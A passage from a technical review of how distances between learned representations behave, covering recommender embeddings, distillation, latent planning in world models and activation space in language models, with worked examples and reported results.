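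Separate penalties remove this freedom. Suppose that for one feature, the squared user entries add up to 4 and the squared item entries to 1, a total of 5. Halving the user sum and doubling the item sum doesn't change the predictions but reduces the total to 4, its lowest possible value. Training therefore settles on a particular scale for each feature. The vectors can still rotate together, but that doesn't affect cosine similarity or Euclidean distance.

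Although the answer is unique, Steck and colleagues leave open whether this scale gives the most meaningful similarities. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, then visually compared the items' cosine similarities with the true clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of one model gave very different patterns of similarity, and the model with separate penalties gave another.

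They suggest several remedies:

- Train the model with cosine similarity from the start, so that the loss depends on the quantity that people will later use.
- Compare users by their rows of predictions, XABᵀ, instead of their vectors. Rescaling doesn't change these rows.
- Normalise the data or correct for the popularity of items before or during training, since normalising the vectors afterwards is too late.

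*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result for models trained on dot products but argues that the problem is the missing normalisation, not cosine similarity. If every vector must have length 1, stretching some features more than others will generally break that rule, so the freedom to rescale features disappears. Cosine distance is then exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. Fixing the length makes the similarities well defined, but it doesn't ensure that they match value, behaviour or anything else outside the model.

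### Many hidden layers, one output

Steck and colleagues studied only linear models but expect similar or worse problems in deep ones. A network with two linear layers already has more freedom than a recommender's features do. If W₁ turns the input into a hidden vector and W₂ turns that into the output, then for any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

An invertible linear transformation can stretch, shear or rotate a network's hidden vectors, and the next layer can undo it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that such a transformation keeps all of a representation's information but can change its cosine similarities. The paper recommends relying on quantities that these transformations do not affect.

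In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) described all the two-layer linear networks that fit a given training set as well as possible. The hidden vectors of these networks can be arranged in almost any way. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, the researchers picked a network whose hidden vectors form an elephant when plotted. It gives the same outputs for the training items as a network whose hidden vectors reflect the hierarchy.

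Changing the weights of a ReLU network can move its hidden vectors without changing its output. For example, you can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. You can also add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, which can move the hidden vectors any distance apart. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then altered its weights until the hidden vectors of 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

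Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an elephant, and the similarities in the ReLU network did reflect the task before this alteration. Braun and colleagues offer a reason. Among linear networks that fit the training data equally well, those with the smallest weights all have the same dot products between hidden vectors, and therefore the same Euclidean distances. The same is true of the networks least affected by random noise in their weights, although their distances can differ from those of the smallest-weight networks. Training methods that favour small weights could therefore produce orderly distances even when the training objective doesn't include them.

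A network can generalise well to new data or resist noise in its input and still have arbitrary distances between its hidden vectors. Even in the solution with the smallest weights, those distances reflect both the task and the statistics of the input.

### Nearly identical predictions, different neighbours

Two networks can also agree closely on their predictions and disagree about which inputs are neighbours. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that assign probabilities to labels by the rule

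p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the last representation of the input, g(y) is a learned vector for label y, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Many image classifiers and language models have this form.

If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole latent space, then f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A. A linear probe can then recover the same information from both. The distances can still differ, because A may stretch some directions more than others.

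Separately trained models never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues studied models that nearly match. Researchers usually measure the difference between two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the models' probabilities for each label, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence can be as small as we like even when no linear map relates the two models' representations.

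Their construction starts with a model whose inputs form one cluster per label, each pointing roughly towards that label's vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so each has different neighbours. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same labels, so their predictions converge, but the clusters don't move. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

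KL divergence misses the difference because it gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Suppose two models look at a picture of a truck:

| | Truck | Ship | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

For the truck, one model gives "ship" nine times the probability of "horse", while the other gives "horse" nine times the probability of "ship". The KL divergence between their outputs is only 0.0018. If the ship and horse probabilities were a hundred times smaller in both models, the divergence would fall to 0.000018, but the ratios would still be nine to one.

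Trained networks can also perform almost equally well with different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one classifier, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two had almost the same test loss, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions were not nearly identical either, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which isn't small.

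A stricter comparison of the outputs rules out such reordering. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance between models based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, which gives unlikely labels full weight. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity measure ignores linear changes that don't affect the outputs. It can't exceed 1, so the bound is only useful when ε is below 1/(2M). For two dimensions that threshold is 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. On artificial data, wider networks were closer together by both measures.

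*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), gives a simpler condition. It proves that if the logit distance between two models is small enough, their representations are nearly linear transformations of each other. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model turns into probabilities. The logit distance is the root of the average squared difference between the two models' logits, after each model's logits are centred on zero. In the truck example, this distance stays at 3.1 when the small probabilities shrink.

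KL divergence does limit logit distance if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

For τ = 0.00001, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below 53,000, compared with 9.7 in the truck example.

The choice of measure matters when one network learns to imitate another, a process called distillation. In the follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise a bird's class and an attribute such as its crest colour. They then trained student networks to imitate only the teacher's class predictions. The table shows how well each network recognised the class, and how well a linear classifier could predict the attribute from the network's representation.

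| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute at random would give 3% accuracy. The student trained on KL divergence therefore matched the teacher's accuracy on classes but lost almost all the information about the attribute that a linear classifier could use. Training on KL divergence also changed which classes were neighbours. On an artificial dataset with seven classes, the teacher and a student trained on logit differences both placed class 1 next to classes 2 and 6. A student trained on KL divergence did not, although all three models classified almost perfectly.

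This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the measure, because on both datasets the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher. Part of their advantage may be that logit differences are easier to train on. Even a logit distance of zero does not determine the matrix A, so two models with identical logits, and therefore identical distances between logit vectors, can still have different Euclidean distances between their representations.

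## Which kind of similarity should training build into distances for planning?

No single kind of similarity works best on every task. For moving around walls, distances that reflect the number of steps to the goal work well and can be learned in several ways. For pushing or gripping an object, training on step counts can improve the encoder, but Euclidean distance can then work better for planning than the learned step count.

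SCALE, from the last section, makes latent distances follow the simulator's state variables, which a real robot's recordings may not include. The methods below need only recorded images and actions.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) used latent distance as a reward for reaching goals. It encoded images with a variational autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images while keeping its vectors close to a standard normal distribution. The reward was the negative Euclidean distance between the vectors of the current image and the goal image. With this reward, a real robot arm learned to push a puck to within 4.5 cm of its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent that used pixel distance. The two agents also had different inputs, but in simulation, switching only the reward to pixel distance slowed learning. However, the autoencoder's loss doesn't account for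 time or obstacles, so two positions on either side of a thin wall could get nearby vectors.

One response is to use latent distance only at very short range. In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) match the agent's current image to the nearest demonstration frame in latent space. They give the agent a bonus only if the two are no further apart than consecutive demonstration frames on average. The bonus is larger for frames closer to the end of the demonstration, so the demonstration supplies the long-range information that latent distance lacks.

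Later methods train the distance itself or change which parts of the vectors it covers. Suppose a recording shows state s and, 12 steps later, state g. The table shows what each training target requires for this pair.

| Target | What training requires | Data for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reaching the goal | The distance from s to g is 1 plus the discounted distance from the next state to g | Consecutive images and a set of goals |
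| Number of steps | The distance from s to g is 12 | Images in recorded order |
| Reachability within a budget | The answer is "yes" for budgets of 12 steps or more and "no" for smaller ones | Images in recorded order |
| Straight paths | Each step from s to g points the same way as the step before | Three consecutive images at a time |
| Predictable directions | Nothing for this pair, but the planner ignores directions that are hard to predict | A frozen encoder and short sequences of images |

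### Learning how far away a goal is

If every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal, the value of a state is minus the discounted number of steps that remain. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train an encoder so that the latent distance d(s, g) equals this number. For each recorded step from s to s′, they compute

x = d(s, g) − 1 − γ · d(s′, g)

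and treat the last distance as fixed. The loss is τx² if x is positive and (1 − τ)x² if it is negative, with τ close to 1. A positive x means that the recorded step reveals a shorter route than the current distance allows for. For example, if the two distances are 8 and 6 and γ is 0.99, x is 8 − 1 − 5.94 = 1.06. At τ = 0.9, this error counts nine times as much as an equally large negative one.

This weighting lets the encoder learn from an agent that moves at random. If half the evidence puts two states 10 steps apart and half puts them 30 apart, the average is 20, but the weighted loss gives 12. The weighting can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance, because a gust of wind that occasionally carries the agent to its goal would look like a route the agent could choose. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased in random environments.

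Discounting also makes distant goals hard to tell apart. At γ = 0.99, the 11th step from the goal adds 0.90 to the correct distance, but the 201st adds only 0.13. Distant pairs are sparse in the training data too, and Destrade and colleagues expect both problems to make their distances less accurate at long range.

They tested the planner in a room divided by a wall with a door, and in mazes whose layouts were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

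| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next vector | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Setting consecutive states 1 apart | 54 | 57 | 46 |
| Value, with Euclidean distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value and prediction, with Euclidean distance | 55 | 75 | 49 |
| Value, with a directed distance | 71 | 96 | 63 |

Value training with Euclidean distance helped in the room but not in the mazes. The directed distance, which can differ between the two directions of travel, did best everywhere, but its lead over prediction in the mazes was only about seven of 80 trials, which could be chance. Adding the prediction loss to the value loss made planning worse or left it unchanged, so the two losses may train the encoder towards different arrangements.

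*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) learns step counts directly. Like Singh, Bai and Xiong train a small network to estimate the number of steps between two frames of the same recording, but they train LeWorldModel's encoder along with it. For frames from different recordings, their loss penalises estimates below a minimum, although some of these states may be close together. They also train the predictor to stay accurate over five of its own steps, the same number the planner uses. Their loss does not favour shorter routes, so detours in the recordings can make the estimates too large. Expert demonstrations contain fewer detours, which reduces this problem.

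### Asking whether the goal is within reach

A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead may only need to estimate whether the agent can reach the goal in that many steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, train a small network to estimate the probability that the agent can get from one state to another within h steps. Their method, RC-aux, also trains the encoder through this network and trains the predictor to predict several steps ahead.

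If two frames are 12 steps apart in a recording, the label is "yes" for a budget of 15 and "no" for a budget of 5. Training needs "no" examples from within the same recording, because otherwise the network could ignore the budget and answer "yes" whenever two frames share a recording. As with step counts, a detour in the data can make a "no" label wrong, because a shorter route may exist.

The answers can't rank two goals that both lie beyond the largest budget, so Li and colleagues keep latent distance in the planning cost:

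cost = ‖predicted end − goal‖² × max(m, 1 − λR)

Here R is the highest estimated probability, across the states on the predicted path, of reaching the goal in the remaining steps. The small constant m keeps the cost above zero. If λ is 0.85 and R is 0.8, the cost falls to 32% of its original value.

With the same amount of extra training, RC-aux had a success rate of 83.6% on Wall, a navigation task with an obstacle, compared with 52.8% for LeWorldModel. In the two-room task, the rates were 98.0% and 88.8%. RC-aux's gains on Reacher and Cube were 4.4 and 3.2 percentage points, which are small compared with the variation between groups of test episodes. On Push-T, its success rate was 0.4 points lower than LeWorldModel's.

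Li and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using only squared latent distance as the planning cost. This shows how each kind of training affects the world model.

| Training added to LeWorldModel | Two-room | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| More of the original training | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Multi-step prediction | 86.4 | 69.6 |
| Reachability within a budget | 92.4 | 60.0 |
| Multi-step prediction and reachability | 93.2 | 74.8 |
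| Multi-step prediction and step counts | 87.6 | 63.6 |

On Wall, most of the improvement comes from training the predictor better, which sets no target for distances. Reachability adds another 5.2 points, while step counts make planning worse than multi-step prediction alone. Budgets therefore seem to be a better training signal than step counts on these two tasks. But the comparison doesn't test step counts as a planning cost, because the planner never used the network that estimated them.

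### When a better measure of time plans worse

Bai and Xiong used their learned step count for planning and compared it with Euclidean distance on the same retrained encoder. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| Task | LeWorldModel, Euclidean | Retrained encoder, Euclidean | Retrained encoder, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room | 97.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reacher | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
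| Push-T | 83.6 | 86.0 | 69.0 |

The learned cost has a small advantage in the two-room task, where the original model already did well. The difference on Reacher is within the variation between runs, and it depends on scoring the whole predicted path. When the planner scored only the final state, the new method reached 74% of goals and LeWorldModel reached 86%, in one test each.

On Push-T, the learned cost is clearly worse for planning than Euclidean distance, although it measures time better. Its rank correlation with the number of steps between frames was 0.914, compared with 0.785 for Euclidean distance. Most failures came after the planner touched the block. Out of 50 episodes, the planner with the learned cost failed about 14 times after contact and once before. With Euclidean distance, it failed six times, all after contact. Getting the block to its target takes fine control of position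 and angle, and Bai and Xiong argue that Euclidean distance preserves these details better. Using the learned cost far from the block and switching abruptly to Euclidean distance near it raised success only to 77.6%.

On Cube, Euclidean planning with the retrained encoder reached 82.2% of goals, up from 68.0% for LeWorldModel, and again did better than the learned cost. RC-aux reached 81.6% in the same test, also with Euclidean planning. Both methods train the predictor over several steps, which may explain the similar gains. In a smaller experiment on Push-T, removing multi-step prediction from Bai and Xiong's training cut Euclidean success from 85.3% to 60.0%. Neither paper tests multi-step prediction alone on Cube, so we can't tell how much of the gain there comes from step counts or budgets.

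Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. LeWorldModel reached 97.4% of two-room goals in Bai and Xiong's tests, 88.8% in Li and colleagues' and 87% in the original paper. These differences are as large as many of the improvements reported for the new methods.

### Improving distances without step counts

Earlier, we saw how a corridor curled around three quarters of a circle can mislead a planner. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalise this kind of bend. For three consecutive vectors z₁, z₂ and z₃, they add the following term to the prediction loss:

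λ · (1 − cosine similarity of z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₂)

The part in brackets is 0 if the path continues in a straight line and 1 if it turns at a right angle, regardless of the length of each step. The states on a straight path would therefore be in the right order, but the distances between them might not be proportional to the number of steps.

Straight paths also make it easier to improve a plan by gradient descent, which adjusts the actions in whichever direction lowers the cost fastest. This is slow if the cost surface curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. For a linear model, z′ = Az + Ba with an invertible matrix B, Wang, Bounou and colleagues prove that the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest is at most

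κ(B)² · ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

where K is the number of predicted steps, ε is the size of A − I (I being the identity matrix), and κ(B) measures how unevenly actions affect the vector. For five steps, the factor after κ(B)² is about 5 if ε is 0.1 and about 141 if ε is 0.3. The theorem explains why the search gets easier, but it doesn't show that latent distance matches the number of steps. The evidence for that is mainly visual, from maps of latent distance in mazes that closely resemble maps of the shortest path.

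The table gives success rates for an encoder that adds a small trained network to frozen image features, used with a planner that revises its actions at every step.

| Task | Without straightening | With straightening |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| U-shaped maze | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| Larger maze | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Push-T | 78.7 | 85.3 |

An encoder trained from scratch improved much more, from 6.7% to 100% on Wall, but it was an unusually weak baseline because its paths bent so sharply without the new loss. With the frozen features and goals 50 steps away, straightening raised success from 72% to 88% in the larger maze but did not help on Push-T, where success went from 26.7% to 24.0%.

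These gains seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that straighter versions of LeWorldModel planned less well on Reacher and in the two-room task. But that finding was a correlation across saved versions of the model, which could differ in many other ways. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) added the straightening loss to LeWorldModel and reports that it can improve planning, most clearly on Cube and in the two-room task. So reducing curvature can help even if straightness is a poor way to choose between models.

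Another option is to keep the encoder unchanged and drop some directions from the distance. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, point out that SIGReg gives variance to every direction, including those that carry no useful signal. To find the useful directions, they fit a matrix that predicts the next vectors from the current one without using the action. Suppose the prediction multiplies the coordinate along some direction by r. If the coordinate has variance 1 at every step, the predicted part has variance r², and the remaining 1 − r² must come from noise. The noise variance is 0.02 for r = 0.99 and 0.91 for r = 0.3.

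The planner then measures Euclidean distance using only the k least noisy directions. Jang and Ryoo constrain the matrix so that these directions stay the same however far ahead it predicts, and choose k by testing planning success on separate episodes. For goals 50 steps away, success rose from 60.0% to 96.7% in the two-room task and from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze. Without using any step counts, the method came within 1.7 percentage points, averaged over six tasks, of Bai and Xiong's learned cost fitted to the same frozen encoder.

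The method gave little or no gain on Push-T, Reacher and Cube. On Cube, a linear probe could read the cube's horizontal position from the 32 most predictable directions with an R² of at least 0.96, but it could recover nothing about the cube's height or the gripper's opening. A planner restricted to these directions would therefore lack information it needs to lift the cube. The method's benefit also depends on how the encoder was trained. In the two-room task, it closed 92% of the gap between the original success rate and 100% for an encoder trained with a SIGReg term, but none of the gap for one trained without any such term.

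### Steps that are hard to reverse

The earlier ledge takes one step to drop off and 20 to climb, so Euclidean distance must be wrong by at least 9.5 steps in one direction. If climbing back is impossible, no finite distance is right in both directions. A planner with a goal on top of the ledge might then let the agent fall, because the ground below looks close to the goal. Wang and Isola (2022) point out in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* that gravity, wind and one-way roads all create such differences between directions.

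A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction. According to *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025), it has to satisfy three conditions:

- The distance from a state to itself is zero.
- No distance is negative.
- The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

The smallest number of steps between states satisfies the last condition, the triangle inequality, because one route from x to z goes through y.

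The encoder can still give each state a single vector, and only the formula for comparing vectors has to change. A simple formula in *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* subtracts the second vector from the first, replaces negative entries with zero, and takes a weighted average of the largest entry and the mean entry. For example, suppose we use only the largest entry, and the top of the ledge is (1, 0) and the bottom is (0, 20). Going down, the differences are 1 and −20, so the distance is 1. Going up, they are −1 and 20, so the distance is 20. Bai and Xiong's cost adds a term of this kind to an ordinary Euclidean distance.

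Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, show that the best achievable value of reaching a goal has the structure of a quasimetric. They designed a training objective for quasimetrics, with a theoretical guarantee that it recovers the optimal values. Agents trained this way learned from less data and performed better on goal-reaching benchmarks, both with images and with state variables as input.

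In world models, there is little evidence yet that directed distances improve planning because they capture direction. The directed distance of Destrade and colleagues improved planning even in the room with a wall, where the way back is as short as the way there. They suggest that it helps by giving the network more flexibility. When Bai and Xiong replaced their directed cost on Push-T with a symmetric one, success with the learned cost fell from 69.3% to 55.3%. But success with Euclidean planning on the retrained encoder also fell, from 85.3% to 57.3%, even though Euclidean planning never uses the directed cost. The symmetric version therefore seems to have damaged the encoder, so the result is weak evidence that modelling one-way steps helps.

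Recordings may also lack the necessary information. Bai and Xiong train step counts only on pairs in the order they occurred. If every demonstration goes down the ledge, the step counts don't show how long it takes to climb back up. A directed formula can represent the difference between going down and climbing up, but the data must still contain evidence of that difference.

### One reward or many goals

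Reachability is the better target when goals change often. As in the earlier open grid example, an encoder that matches value for one goal can merge states that the agent has to tell apart for another. Reachability assigns a number to every ordered pair of states, so a new goal only requires a new goal image. The value that Destrade and colleagues use is like reachability in this respect, because it applies the same penalty to every step towards any goal and is therefore a discounted step count.

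Serving many goals makes the distances harder to learn. A thousand states have a thousand values under one reward, but 999,000 distances between different states if direction matters. Distances learned for a fixed policy add another complication, because they change whenever the policy does. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, defines the distance between two states as the expected number of steps a given policy takes to get from one to the other. The smallest possible number of steps, by contrast, depends only on the environment.

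Similarity in value has an advantage when the task is fixed and much of the scene is irrelevant to it. On Cube, an episode succeeds if the cube ends up near its target, wherever the robot's arm is. The goal image shows the arm too, so a state with the cube in place and the arm elsewhere can be several steps from the pictured state even though the task is complete. A value function for placing the cube would assign all such states the same value.

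A plain step count also treats every step as equal, so it ranks a short route past a hazard above a slightly longer safe one. Giving dangerous steps a larger penalty solves this. The lowest total penalty for reaching a goal is still a quasimetric, as Wang and Isola note, so one directed distance can cover every goal as long as the penalty for each action in each state stays the same.

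## Do distances inside a language model track what it will output?

Distances inside a language model track its output only loosely. Moving an internal vector by a fixed distance may hardly change the output or may change it completely, depending on where the vector starts and which way it moves.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which hold one vector for each token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and call its value at a given layer an activation. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last token's activation after the final layer.

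The target distance is therefore the change in the next-token distribution, which the KL divergence measures. Some of the studies below instead use the Euclidean distance between activations near the end of the model, which is a less direct test because it compares one latent distance with another.

### Flat regions and sharp borders

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how the output changes along a straight line between two activations. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The model's top prediction is "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. For each pair, they did the following:

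1. They ran both prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer. Call these activations A and B.
2. They ran the first prompt again with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
3. For each α, they measured how far the final activation was from the one that the unaltered first prompt produces.
4. They divided this distance by its value at α = 1.

If the output changed at a steady rate, the curve would be a straight line. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between. The model's relative preference between the two top predictions followed a similar curve, so its predictions also jumped. For three pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

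Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region. The curves alone are weak evidence that similar prompts share a region, because each curve is divided by its own final value. A straight line could mean that the output barely changes or that it changes a lot at a steady rate. A larger analysis of prompt pairs also supported the link with meaning, but similar and dissimilar pairs differed less in the bigger Qwen2 models.

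The evidence for the regions themselves is broader. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models with up to seven billion parameters. The jump in the median curve was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The regions therefore come from training and not just from the transformer architecture. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

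On a curve like this, moving 30% of the way from A to B may barely change the output, while a 10% step across the middle accounts for most of the change. Activations that are close together can produce different outputs if they lie on opposite sides of a border, so "near implies similar" holds there only with a very large constant. "Similar implies near" also fails, because activations at opposite ends of a wide region can be far apart and produce nearly the same output.

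### How the borders form

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the flat stretches through the layers of GPT-2 Large. The stretches became flatter and the border sharper with each layer between the altered activation and the point of measurement.

Many mild effects can add up to a sharp border. Suppose each layer squares the ratio between a point's distance from A and its distance from B. A point 40% of the way from A to B starts with a ratio of 2 to 3. After three layers the ratio is 256 to 6,561, which puts the point about 4% of the way to B.

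| Starting position | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The three points start at equal distances from each other. By the end, the first two have almost merged, and the third is near B.

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block (or MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of one type of block at its average along the path, so that only the other type could respond to the altered activation. Fixing the attention blocks had little effect on the curve, but fixing the feedforward blocks removed the flat stretches completely. They tested only one model, and their detailed results focus on one pair of prompts with a clear border.

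Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found borders in newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven to eight billion parameters. They moved along a circle around the origin instead of a straight line, so every vector on the path had the same length, and measured how quickly the output of several consecutive layers changed with the angle. The output changed slowly around each real activation and much faster at a barrier between two of them.

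Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones also lay where the output changes slowly, but pairs of them generally had no barrier between them. A classifier that used only the height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an area under the ROC curve between 0.938 and 0.996 for all models, where 0.5 is chance. The layers therefore separate activations that text produces, but generally not other vectors of typical size and direction.

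The stable regions are less of a problem for comparing real texts, because most points on a line between two activations don't correspond to any text, and real activations seem to lie away from the regions' borders. A very small distance from a real activation is therefore a fairly reliable sign of similar output, but we can't infer much from a larger distance unless we know whether a border lies between the two points.

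The same uncertainty affects steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The effect seems to depend on more than how far the activation moves, so one vector length may not suit every input. Finlayson and colleagues chose the length separately for each input, so that the activation landed in the slow-changing region associated with the desired language. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed length.

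### Equal steps in different directions

How much a step changes the output depends on its direction as well as its starting point. Some of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognisable concept. The approximation is never exact, so we can test whether its error changes the output as much as other errors of the same length.

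Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 small in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024). He replaced activations with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, and separately with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. Across two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the next-token distribution 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to damage the output more than their size would suggest.

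Much of the gap comes from how the random vectors are chosen. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a uniformly random step is spread over all of them. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) drew pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between each pair as the direction of the step. These steps changed the output more than uniformly random steps of the same length. Their effect was generally closer to that of the autoencoder's errors, and nearly the same at layer 6, but how close it was varied considerably between layers.

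So the autoencoder's errors are less unusual than they first seemed, but this doesn't make latent distance look like a better guide to output. Random steps of the same length have different average effects on output, depending on whether they follow the directions in which real activations vary.

Lee and Heimersheim's correction also weakened an earlier result. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving an activation towards another real one changes the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. Both moves partly subtract the original activation, and that subtraction itself has a large effect. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that didn't involve the original activation, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim and Mendel have since added a note saying they are less confident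 in their result.

Lee and Heimersheim also examined end-to-end sparse autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Their reconstructions are generally further from the original activation but change the output little. If we judged reconstructions by Euclidean distance, we would often prefer the one that harms the model's predictions more.

### Would weighting the directions fix the distance?

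If some directions simply matter more than others, we could stretch the space along those directions and then use Euclidean distance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, provide a way to test this. They rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which a late activation had changed by a set amount. Some directions came from the average difference in activations between matched prompts. For example, pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" give a direction for gender. The largest responses differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70 when measured by KL divergence.

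They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the step along each direction, as fractions of the step needed when using that direction alone. They fitted the points at which the output had changed by the set amount to the curve

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and a suitably weighted Euclidean distance predicts the change for every mixture. If p is larger, mixtures have less effect than such a distance predicts, and an even mixture needs a step 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long to produce the same change.

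The average p was 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62) for directions from matched prompts in Gemma-2-9B, and close to 2 for random directions and principal components. Directions from matched prompts also gave values above 2 in five other models, and the result held for different layers and ways of measuring the output.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as evidence that the model corrects small errors while staying responsive to meaningful directions. They acknowledge that the flat regions could have another cause, such as general robustness learned in training.

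The size of the effect matters more than its cause when comparing distances. At p = 2.42, an even mixture needs a step only about 6% longer than a weighted Euclidean distance predicts, so weighting the directions could correct much of the distance's error around these activations. However, the test used the median response to steps from 30 short prompts, so it doesn't show that the same weights would work everywhere in the space.

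### Defining distance by the change in output

We can also calculate the right weights for each activation separately. Suppose we add a small vector δ to an activation. The KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is approximately

½ · δᵀGδ, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, and J gives the rate at which each token's score, or logit, changes with each entry of the activation. The matrix in brackets measures how much the probabilities respond to changes in the logits. J and this matrix together form the pullback Fisher metric, called a pullback because it translates a standard measure of distance between probability distributions into one between activations.

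Suppose a model has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and its activations have two entries. The first entry is the logit for "yes", the logit for "no" is always 0, and the second entry has no effect. The only non-zero entry of G is then P(1 − P), where P is the probability of "yes". At (0, 0), P is 50% and P(1 − P) is 0.25, while at (5, 0), P is 99.3% and P(1 − P) is 0.0066. The same small change to the first activation entry therefore produces about 38 times as much KL divergence at (0, 0) as at (5, 0).

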